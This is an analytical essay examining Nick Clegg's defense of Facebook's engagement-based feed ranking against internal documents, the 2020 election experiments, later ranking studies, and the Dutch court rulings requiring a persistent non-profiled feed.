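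When Clegg published his essay, Facebook had dealt with the boost for health and politics, at least where its software recognized them, and had largely kept it for everything else. He could have cited the 2020 change as proof that the company corrected its mistakes, but he would have had to explain what the mistake was. In August 2021 Facebook announced that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to how likely people were to comment on or share political content. Lars Backstrom, the vice-president of engineering in charge of News Feed ranking, told the Journal that for sensitive subjects such as politics the downsides of relying on engagement outweighed the benefits, which was close to what the critics in Clegg's essay had been saying.

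### The angry reaction

The disclosure that attracted most attention was the weight Facebook's ranking gave to the angry emoji. *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), in the Washington Post, reported that from 2017 the ranking treated emoji reactions, including the angry one, as five times more valuable than likes. A Facebook employee had asked whether this would give the feed a higher ratio of controversial to agreeable content. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts that drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to include misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

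In Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You*, Mike Masnick objected to the Post's headline because "love", "haha", "wow" and "sad" had the same weight as "angry". Facebook had raised the value of all strong reactions, but a reader could easily think it had singled out anger. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, added that people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so "love" did far more to promote posts.

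Both points are correct, and they refute the idea that Facebook set out to boost anger. They are a weaker answer to the complaint about which posts rose in the feed, because the ranking scores each post separately. A political post that attracts mostly angry reactions gets 5 points for each of them, no matter how many love reactions other posts, such as wedding photos, receive.

Facebook lowered the weight of the "angry" reaction in stages. Techdirt dates a first cut, from 5 to 4, to 2018, but Metz reports that all reactions still counted equally in December 2019. By September 2020 "angry" was worth 1.5, and around 1 October Facebook cut it to zero, while "love" and "sad" ended the year at 2. The July 2020 proposal shows that staff had been undecided between 0 and 0.5 and had asked the communications department which was more "externally defendable".

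According to Nieman Lab's summary of the Post's findings (2021), users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence after the cut to zero, and were as active as before. In the same round of changes, Facebook also stopped counting deleted comments and single-character comments, and this second change may account for some of the improvement.

This happened six months before the essay, so Clegg's description of the ranking was more accurate on this point in March 2021 than it would have been a year earlier. But the improvement also weakens his appeal to human nature, as the temporary ranking change after the 2020 election did.

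### Why demotions could fail

Clegg's defense relied heavily on demotions, and Nieman Lab describes how they could fail. Facebook might cut a post's score in half, which was usually enough to push it well down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, so they could stay near the top even after their scores were halved.

"Scary thought: civic demotions not working," one employee wrote. Halving a post's score moves it below the next post only if the next post scores more than half as much. If a misleading post scores 300 and the next post scores 200, the misleading one drops to 150 and falls below the other. If it scores a billion and the next post scores a million, it drops to 500 million and stays on top. Facebook would have had to divide its score by more than a thousand to move it down. The fixed penalty was therefore weakest against the posts that the ranking had favored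 most.

Only a few posts scored that high, but a post at the top of many feeds can reach a lot of people. A more general weakness was that Facebook had to find a bad post before it could demote it. In August 2019, staff estimated that the company had acted on only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform, and wrote that misinformation often went unnoticed until it had spread widely, according to Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin in *Facebook Killed News Feed Fixes Over Fear of Conservative Backlash*.

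That estimate is compatible with the 0.07% or 0.08% that Clegg gave Newton in March 2021. Clegg's figure is hate speech as a share of everything people see, while the staff estimate is the share of hate speech that Facebook caught. Hate speech can be rare even if Facebook acts on almost none of it. The estimate was also 19 months old by the time Clegg spoke, and Facebook's detection may have improved by then.

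### Turning the ranking off

The evidence most favorable to Clegg comes from a test in February 2018, in which a researcher almost entirely switched off News Feed ranking for 0.05% of users. Kantrowitz (2021) first reported the test in *Facebook Removed The News Feed Algorithm In An Experiment*, and Techdirt's *When Facebook Turned Off Its News Feed Algorithm* quotes the main results. Engagement fell significantly, and people hid 50% more posts. They saw more posts from groups and twice as many from public pages they did not follow, often because a friend had commented there. They also spent longer scrolling and saw more advertisements, so Facebook's revenue from them rose.

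The researcher thought people were scrolling in search of something interesting. Another possibility, mentioned in the summary by Cameron and colleagues, is that a duller feed gave people fewer reasons to click away to profiles and pages.

The fall in engagement proves little, since the ranking was designed to raise engagement. The hidden posts are better evidence because users hide posts deliberately, and they support Clegg's comparison of ranking to a spam filter. The revenue figure is evidence against the simplest version of the critics' case, that Facebook ranks posts because an hour of ranked scrolling earns more than an hour of unranked scrolling. Facebook could still have a longer-term motive, since bored users might eventually leave.

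A set of slides from May 2018, "Is Ranking Good?", helps to explain why the unranked feed was so poor. The employee who wrote it, whose name is hidden, called the evidence for ranking "extensive, and nearly universal" and said that people preferred ranked feeds. But ranking had also changed what it meant to add a friend, according to the extracts in *Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin. When software hides the posts of friends people do not care about, having such friends has no drawback, and people collect hundreds of them. Without the software, all their posts arrive at once. The people in the February test had built their networks under ranking, so Facebook could not learn from a few weeks without it what they would have seen if they had chosen their friends for a chronological feed.

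The same author warned that because problematic content is often more engaging, ranking by engagement "runs the risk of favoring the problematic", a line quoted in Gizmodo's *Facebook employees wonder if their algorithmic feed is good for users*. Other employees disagreed in the comments. The slides are one person's argument, but it is coherent, because ranking can be good for users on the whole and still favor the wrong posts. The February test is evidence only about whether ranking is good on the whole, since it compared the existing ranking with almost none, while the dispute over MSI was about which ranking to have.

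### Clegg's replies

In September 2021, Clegg responded to the Journal in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, accusing the paper of "cherry-picking selective quotes" and denying that Facebook willfully ignored inconvenient research. He wrote that some ideas involve trade-offs that are worse than the problem they would fix.

Clegg's defense had some merit. The former employee who spoke to Platformer also thought reporters were giving casual posts too much weight, and the changes of 2020 show that Facebook did act on some of its research. But Clegg does not mention those changes. His specific rebuttals concern vaccines and well-being, and he says nothing about comments, reshares or the Polish parties. He also does not identify what the company was trading off, which in Stepanov's memo was MSI, the measure whose effects her team was trying to correct. In the case of the angry reaction,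 Facebook's own data scientists found a gain with no loss of activity.

At the start of October, shortly before Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes*, Clegg sent Facebook's staff a memo, *Our Position on Polarization and Elections*. It argues that research does not support the idea that Facebook is "the chief cause of polarization". The evidence favors him on that claim, as it did in the essay. The ranking documents contained a narrower claim, that the 2018 change rewarded hostile posts, and on this Clegg conceded something he had not conceded in the essay. Everyone has "a rogue uncle" or an old schoolmate with extreme views, he wrote, and the change "meant you are more likely to come across their posts too".

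The uncle is a well-chosen example because he is family, and the stated purpose of the change was to show people more of their family. But in their memos, the researchers worried mostly about publishers and parties that had learned what the ranking rewarded, and about reshared posts from people the reader had never chosen to follow. Clegg responded by pointing to the company's tools for removing hateful content and reducing the spread of problematic posts, and to hate speech having fallen to about 0.05%. Like his March figure, this one leaves out hostile posts that break no rule.

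A week or so later, Clegg went on television after Haugen had told the Senate that engagement-based ranking helps rage, hate and misinformation spread (Michigan Public, 2021). He said that if Facebook removed its algorithms, people would see "more, not less, hate speech" and more misinformation, because the algorithms work like "giant spam filters" (Fox Business' *Facebook exec says algorithms protect users from ‘more hate speech’*).

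His prediction is plausible, because a feed with no ranking has no demotions either, and the February 2018 test found that people disliked more of what such a feed showed them. But the reported results do not include a count of hate speech or misinformation, so the test does not confirm it. His answer also treats "the algorithms" as a single thing that Facebook must keep or remove whole. Facebook could weaken the software that predicts comments while keeping the software that demotes hate speech, as it had done for civic and health posts eighteen months earlier.

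## Experiments, law and Clegg's later views, 2022 to 2026

### The 2020 election experiments

Clegg had told Newton to expect the 2020 election study's results in the summer of 2021. The first four papers appeared in July 2023, in Science and Nature. Three describe experiments that changed people's feeds for three months around the US presidential election.

Outside academics ran the project with researchers from Meta, Facebook's parent company. The academics took no money from Meta and had the final say on the analysis, and Meta could not block publication. But the company funded the work and supplied 12 co-authors for the paper on chronological feeds, according to University College Dublin, where one of that paper's critics works.

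In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a sample of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed. They had predicted that this would reduce both issue and affective polarization, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*. The change had no significant effect on either.

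It did change what people saw. On both platforms, they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content, fewer slurs, and more content from moderate friends and from sources with politically mixed audiences. Clegg predicted in October 2021 that a Facebook without algorithms would show people more misinformation and hate speech. The experiment supports him on misinformation, but slurs and incivility, which are close to hate speech though not the same, went down.

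The chronological feed also cut the time people spent on the platforms by about a fifth. Participants with the ranked feed spent 73% more time each day than the average monthly user in the United States, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, according to CSMaP's *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*. The volunteers were therefore heavy users. In Facebook's February 2018 test, people with almost no ranking had scrolled for longer. The tests differed in several ways, but people may search a dull feed for a while and then open it less often. If so, Facebook had a commercial reason to keep the ranked feed as the default.

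In another of the experiments, reshared posts were removed from some Facebook users' feeds. *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023) found that these users saw far less political news, including news from untrustworthy sources, and clicked and reacted less. They also knew less about the news, and their polarization did not change significantly. The drop in untrustworthy news fits the warning that Facebook's data scientists had given about reshares. But according to a summary quoted in Platformer's *How Facebook does (and doesn't) shape our political views*, the same users saw more uncivil content, which is harder to reconcile with that warning.

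The third experiment tested the idea that people become polarized by hearing mostly from their own side. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) studied 23,377 users from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For about half of them, Facebook demoted everything from friends, groups and pages that shared their politics, including posts that weren't about politics. Content from like-minded sources fell from 53.7% of what these users saw to 36.2%. Content from the other side rose from 20.7% to 27.9%, and content from sources that leaned neither way rose by more.

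None of the eight main measures of attitudes, including affective polarization, changed detectably. The researchers could confidently rule out effects of 0.12 standard deviations or more (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). They calculated that they could have detected an effect on affective polarization as small as 0.019 standard deviations.

Their data also help show how much of the feed is political, which Clegg and Newton had left open. For the median American user, political content made up 6.9% of views and news 6.7%, so Clegg was right that politics was a small part of the feed. But uncivil content made up 3.15% of views in the comparison group, or about eight posts a day. This is roughly 40 times the share Clegg gave for hate speech, which suggests that his figure left out a lot of unpleasant content.

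### What the experiments could not test

These results are strong evidence that a simple change to one person's feed would not soon make that person less hostile, but weaker evidence about how Facebook's ranking had already affected politics. Many participants had used Facebook for years, and three months may be too short to undo the effects. Nyhan and colleagues also note that showing people more like-minded content might polarize them even if showing them less does not depolarize them.

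A larger gap is that each experiment changed what some users saw while everyone else went on posting as before. If a Polish party had turned negative because of the 2018 ranking change, its posts would have been just as negative in both groups' feeds. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* makes this objection to the chronological-feed study, which could not measure how ranking influences what people post.

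The chronological feed was also an odd alternative to test. According to Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn from the First Studies*, nobody in the Facebook Papers proposed it as a reasonable replacement. Staff wanted changes within the ranked feed, such as a weaker boost for posts likely to spread through reshares, and none of the three experiments tried that.

Clegg described the results in two ways. In his own post, *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (Clegg, 2023), he wrote that there was little evidence that "key features of Meta's platforms alone cause harmful 'affective' polarization". He also acknowledged that the wider questions were "not fully settled". But Inquirer's *Facebook's algorithm not influencing beliefs, study finds* quotes him as saying there was little evidence that "social media causes harmful… polarization". This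 version drops "alone" and replaces "key features" with "social media", so it claims much more than three months of changes to one company's feeds could establish. The version with "alone" is easier to defend, but few serious critics would dispute it.

### The emergency changes

In September 2024, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the paper on the chronological-feed study did not account for changes Facebook made to its ranking while the study was running. Facebook made this series of emergency changes after the November 2020 election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud.

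The comparison group had the ranked feed, which for part of the study was probably better at keeping out misinformation than Facebook's usual one. The study may therefore exaggerate how well ordinary ranking protects people from untrustworthy sources, which is the point on which it supported Clegg's prediction. The study could also have missed some of ordinary ranking's effect on polarization if the emergency ranking was less divisive than usual, but nobody has shown that it was.

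The experiment on like-minded sources is less vulnerable to the objection, because both of its groups kept a ranked feed.

Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of Science that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them much, Courthouse News reported. Meta said it had been forthcoming. Anthony Paik, one of Bagchi's co-authors, concluded that platforms can reduce misinformation by changing their algorithms but may lack a financial incentive to do so.

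### Later experiments on hostile posts

Researchers have since found a way to test ranking without a platform's permission. Volunteers install a browser extension that intercepts the feed and reorders it before it appears.

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to change people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence, and labeled a post hostile if it showed at least four. For a week, the extension moved hostile posts far down some users' feeds and added more of them to other users' feeds. In all, 1,256 people completed the study. *Science* published a later version of the paper in 2025.

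Users who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.11 degrees warmer than their comparison group did, on a scale from 0 to 100. Users who saw more rated it 2.48 degrees colder. The margins of error are wide, and the first effect could be as small as 0.15 degrees, but the two effects are in opposite directions, as expected if the posts caused them.

The result probably differs from the 2020 null result largely because the researchers changed different things. Nyhan and colleagues demoted sources, and uncivil posts fell by only about one a day. On X, the extension demoted an average of 85 hostile posts a day per user, though the median was 22. Politics also made up 32% of what the X users saw, so the same software would have much less to demote in a typical Facebook feed.

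One finding from X supports Clegg. Political posts drew more engagement than other posts, but hostile political posts drew no more than moderate ones. This suggests that ranking by engagement would promote political posts, but would not promote hostile ones over moderate ones.

The best evidence that includes Facebook comes from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), which tested five alternative rankings on 9,386 desktop users of Facebook, X or Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. One ranking demoted insults and outrage and promoted compassion and reasoning. Another added stories from 95 credible news organizations. Taken together, the five reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by about 1.5 degrees out of 100. Stray and colleagues compare this with a long-term rise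 in the United States of about 0.6 degrees a year.

The effect is small, and it is impossible to tell how much of it came from Facebook because each participant's feeds changed on all three platforms. Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media. Such a ranking might have a larger effect if it were applied to everyone, since publishers and politicians would have a reason to change what they post, but the study could not test this.

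The effect on use differed between platforms. With the less polarizing rankings, people spent 0.32 minutes a day more on X and 0.37 minutes (about 22 seconds) less on Facebook. The drop on Facebook was small, but it means the rankings held people's attention slightly less well there.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, offer a different explanation for the null results of 2020. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved users' political opinions to the right. It made them, for example, 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect.

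The ranked feed had led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left the feed. The Facebook study only tested switching ranking off, so it could have missed this kind of influence. The 2018 slides "Is Ranking Good?" had made a similar point about how people add friends on Facebook.

This does not overturn the finding on affective polarization, which did not change on X in either direction. The shift to the right does not carry over to Facebook, because it depended on which posts X's algorithm promoted. The warning about method still applies, because turning an algorithm off does not reveal everything it did while it was on.

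### The right to keep a different feed

Clegg's essay had called for rules made by elected institutions, and in 2022 the European Union adopted the Digital Services Act. The act requires the largest platforms to offer a feed that is not based on profiling the user. It also requires platforms to make it easy to switch between feeds and bans manipulative design.

Meta offered such a feed on Facebook and Instagram, but switched users back to the profiled one whenever they reopened the app or moved to another section. Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, sued in September 2025, hoping for a change before that October's parliamentary election. On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had broken the law. The court wrote that making people choose "again and again" led to "choice fatigue" (quoted in Fabbri, 2026, *Ineffective by design*).

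The Most Recent feed had a similar weakness in 2021, when Clegg promised that people could "override the algorithm". Under the Dutch ruling, a choice that users must keep repeating does not meet the legal requirement.

The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to find, with a penalty of €100,000 for each day of delay. Meta argued that the order should end with the election and that the work would take six to twelve months. Fabbri points out that these two arguments together meant Meta would never have had to comply. On 28 October, the day before the vote, the appeal court suspended the order until the end of the year. Meta introduced the change for about 96% of Dutch users on 6 January 2026, three months after the ruling.

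On 10 March 2026, in *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld the order and doubled the maximum total penalty to €10 million. It rejected a complaint that the arrow for changing feeds on Instagram was too obscure. Meta had by then stopped contesting the breach in those proceedings, although it still disagreed and planned to argue the point in a separate case. In May, Bits of Freedom announced that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will not reexamine the facts.

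Most Dutch users can now choose between a feed that Meta compiles from their profile and a chronological feed of accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom (2026), and Meta has to remember the choice. The order does not cover the rest of the EU.

Fabbri asks whether people will use the new control. X gives some idea, because it already had a visible chronological feed tab in 2023. Before the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues, 24% of participants used that feed and the other 76% used the ranked default. That is a substantial minority, but it also shows how much power a company keeps by choosing the default. The Dutch order lets users opt out of Meta's ranking but doesn't let them change its weights.

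In July 2026 the European Commission went further and objected to the design itself. In preliminary findings, it accused Meta of failing to assess the risks of addictive features, including highly personalized recommendations that put users' brains in "autopilot mode". According to *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA* (Stanciuc, 2026), Meta could face fines of up to $12 billion. The findings reflect a view of users much closer to that of *The Social Dilemma* than to Clegg's "dynamic partnership".

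### Clegg after Meta

Clegg left Meta in January 2025 and published *How to Save the Internet* that September. Paul Barrett, who had led the 2021 review *Fueling the Fire*, quotes the book at length in a hostile review, *In New Book, Nick Clegg Can't Stop Spinning Meta* (Barrett, 2025).

The book repeats the essay's argument that advertisers give platforms no incentive to promote hateful content. Clegg also repeats the distinction he had drawn for Newton between a "sugar rush" and lasting loyalty. He writes that negative emotions may make people engage more and stay longer "in the short term", but that people come back month after month only if they find the experience "useful and meaningful".

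Barrett replies that Clegg offers no evidence for this distinction, and that advertisers want attention above all and have tolerated a lot of hatred to get it. He concedes that their tolerance has limits, since X lost much of its corporate advertising after Elon Musk bought it. The experiment by Stray and colleagues offers a little evidence on the first point. If hostile content held people only briefly, a more constructive feed should have won back their time over six months. It did on X, but Facebook use fell slightly. The test is imperfect because the new rankings also removed posts that people may have valued for other reasons.

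In 2021 Clegg deliberately cited only outside studies, but the book relies on the studies Meta helped to conduct. It repeats his 2023 sentence about "key features of Meta's platforms alone", which Barrett calls a straw man because "only a fool or a polemicist" would blame social media alone. The criticism is fair. Barrett's review found that platforms make polarization worse, and Clegg doesn't answer that finding by denying that they are the sole cause.

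In the book, Clegg extends the essay's idea of shared responsibility beyond people and algorithms. When discussing the protection of young people, he writes that "parents, companies, governments, and individuals" all have a responsibility. He supports stricter age limits for social media and fewer phones in schools, which would limit use rather than give users better controls.

Clegg also still calls for openness, warning that if "the masters of Silicon Valley" refuse it, "the choice will be taken out of their hands". He speaks favorably of a failed 2023 bill that would have made American platforms share more data. Barrett asks why Meta did not disclose such data voluntarily while Clegg was there. He writes that during those years Meta gave researchers faulty data, shut down a New York University project on political advertising, and closed CrowdTangle, a tool that outsiders used to track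 what was spreading on its platforms. Meta also helped fund the American Edge Project, a lobbying campaign against regulation, which the book does not mention.

Barrett, formerly of New York University, has criticized Meta for years, but his most damaging evidence comes from Clegg. In August 2021, five months after the essay, Clegg forwarded Zuckerberg an employee's request for more staff to work on teenagers' mental health. According to a court filing by New Mexico's attorney general, Clegg added that the company's work on well-being was "understaffed and fragmented". In September, he publicly accused the Wall Street Journal of misrepresenting Facebook's research.
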